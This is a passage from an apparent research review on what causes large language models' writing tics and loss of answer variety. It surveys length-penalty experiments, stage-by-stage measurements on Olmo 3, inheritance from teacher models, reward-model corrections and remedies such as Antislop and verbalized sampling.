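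In all three settings, rare word sequences became less common in almost all the newest models' texts. Nouns used as verbs, inanimate subjects and relative clauses without "that" mostly became less common too. Relative clauses with "that" became more common, which suggests that the models were leaving out an optional word. The results for stacked nouns and long dependencies were clear in conversation and coding but not in essays.

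Translation programs tend to produce common wording, so translating text into another language and back would probably make anyone's prose plainer. The differences between models are therefore more informative than the size of the change for any one model. Text from the two Llama models and the base version of Olmo 3 changed little. Text from Olmo's Instruct version changed more, and text from its Think version, which Ai2 trained to reason at length before answering, changed as much as text from the leading commercial models.

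This progression is the best evidence in the study that later training makes prose denser, because all three Olmo models share the same origin. It can't show that verifiable rewards are responsible, because Think also learned from example answers with long chains of reasoning. The base version could take part only in the essays, where the effects were smaller, and a technical fault gave Think its default instructions instead of the researchers' own.

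Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons, which covered seven measures in each of three settings. In eight of these, the 95% intervals didn't overlap. The measures partly detect the same things, so the 19 results aren't independent, but they agree with Kernion's view that the newer model writes more readably. They also mean that a company can make its prose less dense without giving up on mathematics and code. Arena's counts fit too. Opus 5.5's sentences averaged 10.0 words against Opus 5's 12.1, and its answers were slightly longer, at 481 words against 453, as expected if the same content were less compressed.

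### Training with a length penalty

Companies don't let outsiders watch the training of their best models, so Clark's team tested the proposed cause on a small one, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters. The model had to turn a description of an event in a computer format into an English sentence. A program gave 1 point if the sentence was correct and properly formatted, then subtracted λ points for every token.

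The researchers chose events that English can express in a shorter or a longer way. "The book the professor wrote" and "the book that the professor wrote" mean the same thing and were both correct, but the second is one token longer. People use both, and tend to include "that" when what follows is less predictable. The researchers tested whether the model would still vary its choice.

In theory, the model should use the long version less often as the penalty grows. By the same formula as in RLHF, training adds λ × (tokens saved)/β to the log-odds of the short version. Half of the runs used a β of 0.04. In those runs, if the model began by using each version half the time, saving one token would raise the short version's share to 56% at a λ of 0.01, 68% at 0.03 and 92% at 0.1. In the other runs β was zero, so nothing held the model near its starting point.

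The runs with a KL penalty moved gradually towards the short versions, as the formula predicts. Without a KL penalty, every length penalty the team tried, even 0.01 points per token, led the model to leave out "that" more than 98% of the time in the constructions it had trained on. The model could already get the sentences right, and among correct sentences only length changed the reward. The team used GRPO without dividing by each group's standard deviation, a step that would have made tiny differences in length count for more.

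The model also began to drop "that" from phrases such as "sure that the door was locked", which its training set didn't include. It didn't become more concise in general. Of four less closely related constructions, only one changed, with the model shifting from "the roof of the old house" towards "the old house's roof" when trained without a KL penalty. Its use of passive sentences and "in order to" didn't change, and it already wrote "all the cookies" instead of "all of the cookies" nearly every time.

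With neither a length penalty nor a KL penalty, the three repetitions of the experiment ended with quite different habits, ranging from never using the short version to always using it, even though the reward favoured neither. An automatic check can thus turn an arbitrary choice into a fixed habit, much as Sinha and colleagues' theory of reinforcement predicts. But such accidents are unlikely to be the main source of tics, because they would tend to give each company's models different ones, and many of the best-known tics are common to several companies' models.

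The experiment shows that a length penalty can change grammar without anyone asking for a change of style. It is less certain that this happened to Claude or GPT. Clark and colleagues argue that limited context pressures models to write densely, but they don't know what penalties the companies used. They consider human feedback an unlikely source because it has usually rewarded longer answers. That assumption was safer for older reward models. Some of the newer ones that Fein and colleagues tested preferred short correct answers to padded ones, so preference training may now also encourage dense writing.

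Other work suggests that training for correctness neglects style but doesn't have to. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) combines an automatic correctness check with a second reward for text that resembles human answers. Models trained with both were as accurate as models trained with the check alone, and did better on qualities that a program can't verify. Training with the check alone had made some of those qualities worse. If good prose and correct answers conflicted, the second reward should have reduced accuracy.

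No automatic check can tell whether writing is good, so developers who want to reward good writing without human raters have to rely on a model's judgment. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) finds that standard model judges underrate expert human writing relative to fluent model prose, even when given a detailed list of criteria. It also reports that training had moved sentence length, paragraphing and semicolon use away from human norms. Simple programs that rewarded more human figures moved them back without changing the model judges' scores, which apparently didn't depend on the features that had drifted most. Replacing human raters with a model therefore still leaves the style dependent on a judge's taste, and there may be nobody to notice when that taste is poor.

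### Which tics each cause could explain

Imitation is the natural explanation for tics that are ordinary in some kind of human text. Textbooks and manuals have many headings, numbered steps and sentences that begin with "However", so a model that always writes explanations will use many too. RLHF can make a rare phrase common only if the model already has a small tendency to use it, and imitation could also be the source of that tendency.

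Imitation explains tics much less well when they are excessive for their own genre. Zamaraeva and colleagues compared papers with other papers, so genre can't account for GPT-6-sol's eighteenfold overuse of "rather than". Imitation also doesn't easily explain why GPT-4o didn't share the habit, unless the two models learned from very different texts. GPT-6-sol's training text probably contained more AI writing, but not enough to make a common phrase eighteen times as frequent.

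Rewards for short, correct answers could explain compressed habits such as dropping "that", stacking nouns, and using nouns as verbs ("calendar it"). They might also explain the technical vocabulary of Claudish, where one borrowed term replaces a clause. But these rewards can't be the only source of dense prose, because Reinhart and colleagues found GPT-4o's writing heavy with nouns in 2024, before the period that Kernion blames.

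The same rewards should make several older tics less common, because padding, closing summaries and groups of three all use extra tokens. A length penalty should also shorten corrective phrasing like "not just a record, but a way to understand yourself" to "a way to understand yourself". Yet corrective phrasing is still very common in newer models such as GPT-6 Astra.

A defender could reply that a contrast is useful when a model is solving a problem. When the model is looking for a bug, it may help to write that the fault is not in the parser but in the cache, because this rules out a wrong answer. If such sentences often appear in successful solutions, training would reinforce them, and the pattern could spread to advice about diaries. Nobody seems to have tested this. Researchers could count contrast formulas in a model's successful and failed attempts at the same problems, then see whether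 training on those problems alone makes the formula more common in its essays.

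## At which stage of training the style and the sameness appear

If raters' preferences cause the tics and the sameness, both should appear during preference training and not before. To test this, researchers need copies of the same model from different points in its training, but most developers release at most two, the base model and the finished assistant.

### Grammar and vocabulary after the base stage

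Reinhart and colleagues studied the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. In 8,290 sets of matched texts, they counted 66 features, such as hedges, passives and participial clauses, that the linguist Douglas Biber had used to compare kinds of writing. The base models used these features at rates close to people's. Both Instruct models, like GPT-4o, relied heavily on participial clauses and on nouns made from verbs or adjectives.

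Bigger models didn't write more like people. When a classifier used the 66 features to identify each text's source, its mistakes were mostly between the small and large versions of the same kind of model. The 70B Instruct model's writing was therefore closer to the 8B Instruct model's than to its own base model's. A simple classifier could tell people's text from an assistant's more than 90% of the time, but from a Llama base model's only about 75% of the time. A more flexible classifier did much better on the base models, so they don't write exactly like people either.

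The vocabulary changed in the same way. The Llama Instruct models used "palpable" nearly 50 times as often as humans. The base models' most overused words included "bananas", "Rambo" and "Verona", which look like accidents of a few texts. This agrees with Juzek and Ward's word counts for Llama 3.2. Reinhart and colleagues conclude that the word choice comes from later training and not just from the original training text, but they can't say which part of later training, because the developers haven't published the details.

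The test suits base models, since text prediction trains them to continue a passage in the same style. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* found that the base version of Llama 3.1 came closest to the human range of styles. The sampling settings also matter. A version of GPT-3.5 that simply continued texts did very well at a sampling temperature of 1 but came second to last at a temperature of 0.

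Later training is a likelier source of chat models' grammar and vocabulary than of their headings and lists. In Freeburg's test, ten essays by the base version of Llama 3.1 8B contained 28 headings, bullets and other markdown features. The base models in Mahapatra's study also already overused many of the features it examined.

Few studies have examined how later training affects the variety of a model's grammar, as *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) points out. That study compares older base models with newer assistants, so it can't separate the effect of later training from other changes between the two generations.

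### Variety in Olmo 3 after each stage

Earlier studies traced the loss of variety to different stages of training, including DPO for stories and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) for reasoning problems. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) could examine the stages more closely because Ai2 had released copies of its 7-billion-parameter model Olmo 3 from every stage. They tested 13 copies on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, stories and questions about contested values. Each copy answered every request 16 times.

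The copies belong to three lines of training:

- For Think, Ai2 fine-tuned the base model on about 2.3 million examples of long reasoning by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. It then applied DPO, and finally reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.
- Instruct went through the same three stages, but its 2.2 million fine-tuning examples left out the reasoning and came from more sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1.
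- The six RL-Zero models skipped SFT and DPO and went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

The team measured variety in four ways: how much the wording differed, how far apart the answers were in meaning (the average distance between their embeddings), how often they contradicted one another, and how many distinct answers there were among the sixteen. The table uses the measure of meaning and shows how much variety each stage removed or added, in percentage points of the base model's variety, averaged over the 15 tasks.

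| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

In these figures, most of the loss of variety in both Think and Instruct happened before preference training began. This is evidence against the simplest version of the feedback explanation, at least as an account of that loss.

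The Instruct row doesn't show that Ai2 started Instruct's fine-tuning from the fine-tuned Think model, not the base model. SFT had already cut Think's variety to 38% of the base model's level. A second round of SFT, on the broader set of examples, raised it to 62%, and DPO then cut it to 39%.

The results also differ widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. The next table shows the percentage of the base model's variety that remained after each step of Instruct's actual training path.

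| Task | Think's SFT | Instruct's SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 44 | 51 | 42 | 37 |
| Contested questions | 25 | 35 | 24 | 22 |
| Varied user requests (WildBench) | 48 | 39 | 36 | 35 |
| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 30 | 80 | 27 | 26 |
| Average of all 15 tasks | 38 | 62 | 39 | 34 |

DPO removed 53 points of variety from the news summaries, but only 2 to 11 points from the three tasks most like ordinary conversation. For those tasks, supervised fine-tuning caused most of the loss in both Instruct and Think. The paper says that Think lost more variety than Instruct during supervised fine-tuning on every task, but in its own figures Instruct lost more on WildBench and on a test of following instructions.

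Some of the lost variety was among wrong answers. The base model solved 56% of a set of school mathematics problems and the final Think model solved 93%, and mistakes can differ in more ways than correct solutions can. The team therefore repeated the comparison using only correct answers on six tasks with checkable answers. Less than 10% of the loss remained on one coding test, 57–64% on mathematics and 83% on following instructions.

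Stories have no correct answer, so the same correction isn't possible. The base model's sixteen stories amounted to about 6.9 different stories, while each final assistant's sixteen amounted to about 2.6. A GPT-4.1 mini judge preferred the assistants' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. This preference probably reflects more than a model judge's taste for model prose, because base models are poor at following requests.

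RL-Zero's 93% suggests that verifiable rewards do little to make answers alike, although rewards for working code reduced variety more than rewards for following instructions did. But these models had also learned much less, solving only 50–61% of the school mathematics problems, and the judge rated their stories no higher than the base model's. They probably kept their variety in stories because the training hardly changed how they wrote them. Reinforcement learning could narrow answers sharply when it came after SFT and DPO. On the school mathematics problems, it removed another 37 points of Instruct's variety.

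Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether writing out the reasoning makes the Think models' answers alike. They had the models answer without it and report that variety didn't recover. That is true of most tasks, but news summaries are a clear exception in their figures, where the fine-tuned model's variety score rose from 0.083 to 0.249. Summaries written without reasoning were also much worse, so some of that variety may have come from failed summaries.

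None of this measures tics, and answers can become more alike in meaning while their wording becomes more varied. For Think's stories, the measure of variety in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20 while the measure of variety in wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, perhaps because the base model often repeated itself. Since the copies are public, someone could easily count contrast formulas and groups of three after each stage. Clark and colleagues found denser prose in Olmo 3's assistant versions than in its base version, but they didn't test the stages in between.

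### Habits that come from a teacher model

The loss during SFT is hard to interpret because other assistants wrote many of the example answers. OpenAI had trained the GPT models with human feedback, and the two reasoning models had also gone through later training of their own. A model can learn from such examples a habit that the assistant that wrote them picked up from feedback, as may have happened with OpenAI's goblins. The loss then appears during SFT, although feedback in the earlier model's training caused it.

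Student models pick up their teachers' sentence patterns. Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught You That?*, fine-tuned copies of the small model GPT-2 (the students) on answers from five larger models (the teachers). They reduced each text to its sequence of parts of speech, so that "the old house" became determiner, adjective, noun. A classifier trained on the sequences common in each teacher's writing identified a student's teacher correctly 51% to 71% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 20% by chance.

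These patterns can also survive further training. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, studied two models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on answers from DeepSeek-R1, and twelve models that various groups had made from those two. Ten of the twelve had since gone through reward-based or similar training without seeing any more of R1's answers. The paper's method used only sequences of parts of speech, and it picked R1 from a pool of candidates as the teacher of all twelve. It didn't pick R1 for the two original models before DeepSeek fine-tuned them, so the resemblance to R1 appeared during fine-tuning.

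A grammatical pattern can identify a model without readers ever noticing it, as when the model puts an adverb in an unusual place. But the same kind of imitation could easily pass on patterns that readers do notice, such as participial clauses or "not X, but Y".

An experiment could separate inherited feedback from the effects of fine-tuning itself. It would use one base model, one list of requests and one amount of data, and change only who wrote the example answers:

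1. Many different people.
2. A teacher model saved just before its preference training.
3. The same teacher saved just after it.

If the third student has many more tics or much less variety than the second, the difference comes from the teacher's preference training. If the second and third are alike but both are less varied than the first, the cause is imitating a single model, whether or not that model had preference training. If even the first student's answers are much more alike than those of the people it learned from, the cause is fine-tuning. The teacher would also have to start from human examples. Olmo 3's saved versions wouldn't work, because the one from before preference training had already learned from GPT models.

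### Fine-tuning in both directions

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* already provides some evidence about the first of these students. It measures variety by how often two independent answers to the same question agree, then divides the model's rate of agreement by the human rate. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers are as varied as people's, and a ratio of 2 means the model has in effect half as many different answers as people do.

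The study fine-tuned four small assistant models on people's answers to three large opinion surveys. Three started with typical ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. After fine-tuning on more than about 3,000 examples, all four came within 10% of the human level on all three surveys. The models had already been trained as assistants, so fine-tuning on human answers undid a narrowness that earlier training had left.

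Fine-tuning on too few examples can make a model's answers less varied. The fourth model, Qwen3.5-2B, started close to human variety, but its ratio on one survey rose to 2.22 before it recovered. Random error alone can cause this. If people split evenly between two answers, two people agree half the time. If one small dataset teaches a model a 60–40 split and another teaches it 40–60, the splits average to the correct 50–50, but two answers from either model match 52% of the time.

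A model can also start with too much variety. If people split 90–10 between two answers, two people chosen at random will agree 82% of the time, but two answers from a model that has learned only a 70–30 split will match 58% of the time. In the study's tests on computer programs, the two Qwen models' programs varied more than people's and the two Gemma models' varied less. Fine-tuning on human programs moved all four models towards the human level.

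The study proves that the model's rate of agreement can't differ from the target's by more than the square root of the KL divergence between them. This is a useful guarantee for a survey question, where a divergence of 0.01 limits the difference to 0.1. But over a 500-token essay, a divergence of 0.01 per token adds up to 5. The limit is then above 1, which is no constraint because two rates can't differ by more than 1. The result may still hold for essays in practice, but neither the proof nor the experiments show this.

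If fine-tuning copies the variety of its examples, Think's large loss of variety probably has more to do with its two teachers than with supervised fine-tuning as a method. Instruct's partial recovery with more teachers fits this explanation, though Karouzos and colleagues didn't vary the number of teachers separately from everything else. One-sided examples can change a model's answers very quickly. In Dierking and colleagues' experiments, supervised fine-tuning made models choose the trained side of a cultural question nearly every time within a small part of the first pass through the data.

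### Another family, another pattern

Olmo 3's pattern doesn't hold for every model. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked models to choose at random, for instance to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. They measured error as the share of answers that would have to change to match the request. In OLMo 2, an earlier Ai2 model, the error was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning. DPO added about as much error as SFT did. The last increase may be due to chance, because the averages moved by up to 0.04 when the researchers repeated a similar test on other models.

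The same researchers found a large increase, from 0.20 to 0.45, between the base and assistant versions of Mistral 7B. According to public descriptions, the assistant version had SFT but no RLHF, so a model can apparently lose variety on this test without any preference training of its own. But Mistral's example answers may have come from other assistants, and OLMo 2's fine-tuning data included answers by GPT-4o, so both models may have inherited their sameness from other models.

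Further training doesn't always have this effect. A version of Qwen2.5 trained on trillions more tokens, mostly without instructions, had a slightly lower error than the original base model (0.168 against 0.203), while the assistant version's error was 0.540. This suggests that learning to be an assistant matters more than the amount of training, although choosing at random between A and B is very different from writing an essay.

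### When the order of the stages matters

How much a training stage reduces a model's variety depends on how much earlier stages have already reduced it. Suppose SFT and DPO could each cut variety to 35% of the base level, but no further. Whichever came first would remove 65 points, and the other would remove none. The 4 points that DPO removed in Think may therefore be a poor measure of how strongly DPO narrows a model. Think and Instruct ended at similar levels, 38% and 34%, by different routes, as one would expect if either stage can reach some lower limit. Applying DPO directly to the base model would be a fairer test.

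A change during preference training can also come from the style of the training answers rather than from anyone's preferences. DPO raises the probability of whole answers, which other models may have written, so the model being trained can pick up their phrases at this stage too. In Instruct, the preference data included pairs that a GPT model had judged. A rise in some tic during DPO could come from the judge's preferences, the writer's style, or both.

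Comparing training stages is much better for ruling out causes than for proving them. If a base model already uses headings as often as its assistant version does, preference training didn't create the habit in that model. If a word first becomes common during supervised fine-tuning, that model's own raters didn't introduce it, although an earlier model's raters might have. To show that preferences cause a habit, a developer would have to keep the same pairs of answers and change only which answer in each pair is marked as better.

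## Whether changing the feedback changes the style

If feedback produces the tics, a developer who changes only the feedback should get a model with different tics. Peng and colleagues have outlined, but not yet run, such an experiment for the Mandarin "not X, but Y" formula. Every run would start from the same fine-tuned model and use the same prompts, data sources and amount of training. Only the preference pairs containing the formula would change. Researchers have tried less controlled interventions. Some correct a reward model but never train a chat model with it, and others retrain a chat model without knowing where its habits came from.

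### Does existing feedback favour the contrast formula?

Peng's team checked whether existing feedback favors the "not X, but Y" construction. They gave five reward models two versions of the same Mandarin answers, one with "not X, but Y" and one reordered to "Y, not X". Where the answer didn't need the contrast, three of the models scored "not X, but Y" higher in 68% to 77% of the comparisons that weren't ties. A fourth favored it more weakly, and the fifth favored the reordered version. The reordered sentences may have scored lower because they read less smoothly than the originals, but the three models still favored "not X, but Y" when the team used only pairs that another model had scored as equally good.

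Public preference data show the same tendency. In the data for Tülu 3, an open model from Ai2, 14.7% more chosen answers than rejected ones contained the formula. In the data for OLMo 2, the figure was 26.5%. If few pairs had the formula in both answers, an answer with it beat one without it about 53% of the time in the Tülu 3 data and 56% in the OLMo 2 data. Optimisation could magnify such slight majorities, and the formula did become more frequent in both models during DPO. It had also become more frequent during SFT in all five model families that the team examined.

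The increase was small, though, which is a problem for the feedback explanation. The team tested twelve saved copies of open models, from base models to DPO versions. Ten used the formula less than 0.5 times per 10,000 characters, and the highest rate was 1.41. Human writers used it 0.94 times and the commercial models 2.4 to 8.7 times. Use of the formula therefore rose with preference training on public data, as expected, but stayed far below the commercial models' rates. The companies may optimise harder or have raters with stronger preferences for the formula, or their models may get the habit from another source.

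### Teaching a reward model to mark a feature down

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the reward models that had favoured padding, jargon and vagueness more than people did. To reduce the preference for jargon, they took training pairs in which neither answer contained any, had GPT-4o add jargon to the rejected answer, and kept the other answer marked as better. They made 500 to 1,000 such pairs for each feature, sometimes added ordinary pairs, and trained the finished reward models a little further on them.

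The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets. The middle column gives how often the reward models chose the answer with more of the feature, and the last column gives how often their choice differed from the human majority's.

| Feature | Choosing the answer with more of it | Disagreeing with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
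| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

On average, the reward models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The extra pairs clearly worked for jargon and vagueness. For length, the models chose padded answers less often but were hardly better at identifying which ones people disliked, so they seem to have learned to penalize long answers in general. For structure, the models had already matched people's choices quite well, so the extra pairs probably overcorrected.

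The method is limited because the pairs contain no new human judgments about jargon or lists. The researchers decide that a feature is bad, and the reward model learns to score it lower, whether or not people agree. The test was also fairly easy, because GPT-4o used the same instructions to add the features to the training and test pairs.

The corrections had little effect on general accuracy, as measured by RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model can pick the better answer. When the team corrected length, jargon and vagueness together, the score fell by about 0.9% on average. But they didn't train a chat model with any of the corrected reward models. In theory, a chat model trained that way would use less jargon, since jargon would now lower its reward, but we can't tell from this experiment how much less.

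### Training a chat model against its own tics

*Antislop* retrains chat models without using raters. Its program first lists the words and phrases that a model overuses in fiction. Whenever the model starts to write one of them, the program goes back to the first token of the phrase and finds other words the model might plausibly have written. For example, if the model was about to name a princess in a story "Elara", the program records "Elara" as the rejected choice and names such as "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde" as acceptable ones.

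The team trained Gemma 3 12B on these choices with DPO and, separately, with their own method, final token preference optimisation (FTPO). FTPO adjusts the model's scores for the competing tokens, keeps the scores for other tokens near their original values, and stops widening the gap once the alternatives have a sufficient lead. GPT-5 judged the writing quality.

| Training | Patterns on the list | Reduction in their use | Writing quality (of 100) | Variety of vocabulary |
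|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 67.8 | 100 |
| DPO | 2,000 | 82% | 63.0 | 91 |
| DPO | 8,000 | 81% | 54.6 | 74 |
| FTPO | 2,000 | 92% | 68.9 | 101 |
| FTPO | 8,000 | 83% | 67.5 | 95 |

So changing the training feedback can remove most of a model's known tics, and with a careful enough method the writing doesn't get worse. With FTPO, the model's accuracy on school mathematics also stayed within about one percentage point of its original level. The count could have missed new favourite phrases that weren't on the list, but a model that had just swapped a few old favourites for new ones would probably have scored lower for vocabulary.

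This is good evidence that feedback can control style, but much weaker evidence that feedback created it. The same training would presumably remove a phrase that the model had learned from textbooks or from another model's answers. OpenAI's removal of the goblin reward is better evidence about where the style came from, because the company had already found that the reward favoured the word. But OpenAI filtered the training data at the same time, which makes the effect of removing the reward harder to isolate.

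### Turning down "not X, but Y"

Boggia tried several remedies for the contrast formula, mostly in Italian. The table gives the formula's frequency per 10,000 words. People used it about 12 times in argumentative writing and 14 times in speeches.

| Remedy | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on 570 pairs of emphatic and plain answers | 60.3 | 68.9 |
| SFT on the plain answers from 797 pairs | 75.4 | 1.7 |
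| A one-line instruction to avoid the formula (arguments only) | 56.9 | 17.2 |
| Writing six answers and keeping the one that uses it least | 59.9 | 20.9 |
| Rewriting the finished answer | 59.9 | 0.0 |

The first row is only weak evidence against the view that feedback controls the habit. The model used the formula more after training on pairs that marked it as worse, but the untrained rate varied between about 60 and 75 from one run to another, so a rise from 60 to 69 could easily be chance. The DPO run also had fewer pairs than the SFT run, and Boggia hadn't yet filtered them for meaning. *Antislop* got DPO to work on a different model with pairs that identified the exact token to avoid. Boggia's pairs were whole answers, which probably gave a small training run much less information about what to avoid.

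SFT's success matters just as much for identifying the cause. Qwen2.5 7B was trained only on plain answers, without comparisons, and it almost stopped using the formula. If a few hundred examples can remove a habit, examples could presumably also create one, which fits the rival explanation that the style comes from other parts of training.

SFT removed too much of the formula, which people also use. Boggia had trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the original model, and could therefore reduce its effect without retraining. At three-quarters strength, the formula appeared 12.3 times per 10,000 words in arguments, almost exactly the human rate. The setting didn't suit every genre. At a quarter of full strength, the rate in promotional texts rose from 68.5 to 96.0.

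The human rate used as the target may be too high. When Boggia checked an early version of the Italian detector by hand, 82% of the cases it found in model text were real, compared with only 17% in human text. If the later human counts are inflated in the same way, an adapter set to match them would leave the model using the formula more than people do. The pilots are also small. The adapter results come from six prompts, and nobody systematically checked whether the plainer texts kept their meaning.

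The instruction was the easiest remedy to apply, and it worked on three sizes of Claude. It cut use of the formula by 72% in speeches and by 48% in promotional texts, though the second result could be due to chance. The two larger models stopped using the formula altogether, so they could evidently write without it, even though they used it by default.

### Keeping the feedback and changing the penalty

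Slocum and colleagues leave the raters' judgments alone and change how strongly training magnifies them. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, relies on the fact that the KL penalty does two jobs. It rewards the model for spreading its probability over many answers, and it discourages answers that the starting model would have found unlikely. In ordinary RLHF and DPO, β sets the strength of both. Slocum's team gives each its own weight, so that training maximises

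> average of r(x, y) + α · H(π) − β · H(π, π_ref)

H(π) is the entropy of the model's answers, which is high when the model has many different ones. H(π, π_ref) is the cross-entropy, which is high when the model gives answers that the starting model rarely would. (This α has nothing to do with the α for typicality bias.) If α equals β, the formula is the ordinary one. Otherwise the optimum becomes

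> π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(β/α) · exp(r(x, y)/α)

The reward is now divided by α, so training magnifies preferences less as α increases. If two phrasings start out equally common and 52.4% of raters prefer one of them, a model trained the ordinary way with a β of 0.1 uses the favoured phrasing 72% of the time. Raising α to 0.2 lowers this to 62%, and raising it to 1 lowers it to 52.4%, matching the raters' split.

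But a larger α also flattens the starting model's probabilities. If the favoured phrasing began at 1%, ordinary training would raise it to 2.6%, whereas an α of 0.2 would raise it to 14%. The method therefore counters loss of variety but could make some tics worse, since a tic is often a phrase the base model hardly used.

The team trained Mistral 7B on Anthropic's preference data and compared their method with DPO at a higher sampling temperature, the usual way to get more varied answers. Their method gave a better trade-off between quality and variety in all nine comparisons, which paired each of three quality measures with each of three variety measures. Against more refined ways of sampling, it was best in six. Raising the temperature does badly because it makes every token more random, and one odd token can ruin the rest of the answer. In a set of two-sentence stories about a doctor,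 the DPO model's stories kept using the name Dr. Amelia. At a temperature of 1.4 the names varied, but one story broke down into fragments of computer code. The new method gave different names and readable prose, though one of its stories introduced a character called Brenden and then seemed to lose track of him.

More variety still lowers quality. On easy and medium mathematics problems, ordinary DPO did best. But on the hardest school problems, where the model had 128 attempts, the new method beat it by 10%, because trying different approaches helps when the obvious one fails.

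The results fit the theory that optimisation magnifies slight preferences, since training on the same judgments with a different penalty produced more varied answers. But they can't confirm it, because flattening a model's probabilities would make its answers more varied regardless of what had reduced their variety.

### Asking for several answers

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy for typicality bias that involves no training, called verbalized sampling. Instead of asking for a joke about coffee, the user asks for five jokes, each with its probability. Zhang's team reasons that a model trained to give the most typical answer will respond to a request for one joke with the most typical joke. The most typical response to a request for five is a set of jokes, and those have to differ from each other.

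In poems, stories and jokes, the method gave 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as a direct request. Larger models gained more, and the more complicated prompt harmed their writing less. When asked directly to name a US state, models mostly answered California or Texas. When asked for states with probabilities, Claude 4 Sonnet gave probabilities close to how often each state appears in a large collection of web text.

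The team also tested the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 after each stage of training. The base model's poems scored 45.4% on their measure of variety. With a direct request, the score fell to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO, so SFT caused the larger loss here too. With verbalized sampling, it stayed at about 30% from SFT onwards. After DPO, verbalized sampling kept 66.8% of the base model's variety, compared with 23.8% for a direct request.

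A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so the model must still have been able to write the other poems after DPO. DPO seems mostly to have changed which poem this model writes by default. The variety that the prompt failed to recover was already missing after SFT, though some of the base model's extra variety may have been bad poetry.

This doesn't show what hid the variety. Typicality bias would leave the alternatives in the model, but so would accidental differences in reward or narrow example answers. The prompt may also work simply because a model that writes five jokes in one reply can avoid repeating the earlier ones, which it can't do when five people each ask for one.

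Some evidence supports the simpler reason. When people rated the variety of pairs of jokes from 1 to 4, direct requests scored 1.83, requests for five jokes 2.93, and requests for five jokes with probabilities 3.01, so nearly all the improvement came from asking for a list. For stories, however, a plain list scored almost the same as a direct request (2.76 against 2.74), and adding probabilities raised the score to 3.06. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested questions with many short correct answers and found that simply asking for all of them worked about as well as verbalized sampling, or better. With GPT-4o and up to 100 answers, the simple request covered 92.8% of the possible answers and the original verbalized sampling prompt 77.6%. Most of that gap arose because the verbalized sampling prompt put its instruction in the system prompt, and a simple request put there did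 no better.

Verbalized sampling also doesn't remove tics. Zhang's team prints three stories that a model wrote when prompted directly with the opening "Without a goodbye", and in all three a woman called Elara vanishes, leaving one side of the bed cold. With verbalized sampling, the model wrote about an email from a friend, the death of the last star and a DJ's collapse. These plots vary much more, but the music in the DJ story stops with "Not a fade-out, not a final crashing cymbal, but an abrupt, jarring silence", and the story about the star has a similar contrast.

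### Feedback from trained writers

Training a model on skilled writers' judgments would test the feedback explanation better than using a list of banned phrases, because it would change whose taste the model learns. In the experiment with 50 authors' styles, trained writers' choices differed from general readers' and were more consistent, so a reward model would have a clearer preference to learn.

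A developer could have ordinary raters and writers judge the same pairs of model answers, train a reward model on each group's choices, and use each reward model to train a separate copy of the same chat model. If ordinary raters' taste causes the tics, the copy trained on the writers' choices should have far fewer of them. If both copies ended up with the same tics, the difference in taste would matter much less than critics suppose.

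Chakrabarty's team put writers' corrections into prompts and fine-tuned GPT-4o on authors' books. Neither method used the writers' choices as a reward, so the results don't show how doing so would change a model's style.

### Why developers may not bother

Leading models still have many tics, which is odd if tics are this easy to reduce. In Interconnects' *Why AI writing is mid*, Nathan Lambert, who works on Ai2's Olmo models, argues that developers could train a very good writer but that nearly everything about their process works against it. Preference training balances many aims, and style is rarely a leading one, partly because it is hard to measure. Averaging over many users suppresses any distinctive voice. Raters often earn a fixed amount per item, so a rich answer that takes longer to read lowers their hourly pay.

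Lambert also thinks no company will give up ability in mathematics or coding for slightly better prose, because the money isn't in prose. He says that GPT-4.5 wrote a little better than other models, but that OpenAI withdrew it almost immediately because it was slow and uneconomic. He doesn't consider these priorities foolish. He says that literary prose would be worse for most of what he uses AI for, and that people will never read most of what AI agents write.

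According to Futurism's *Regression to Mean*, Sam Altman told developers in January 2026 that OpenAI had "screwed that up", referring to GPT-5.2's writing, after putting most of its effort into reasoning, coding and similar skills. He hoped that later versions would write much better than GPT-4.5. Yet GPT-6 Astra, a later model, still overuses corrective phrasing, according to an industry study that Zamaraeva and colleagues cite.

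The experiments support Lambert's claim about priorities more than his claim that improving style weakens other abilities. *Antislop* removed most of a model's overused phrases with little effect on its mathematics, and Boggia's adapter needed only a single graphics processor. Both used fairly small models, but Anthropic made its models' prose less dense between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, so a leading company can change its models' style when it decides to. Altman also described a choice about where to put effort, which is different from finding that better prose makes a model worse at code.

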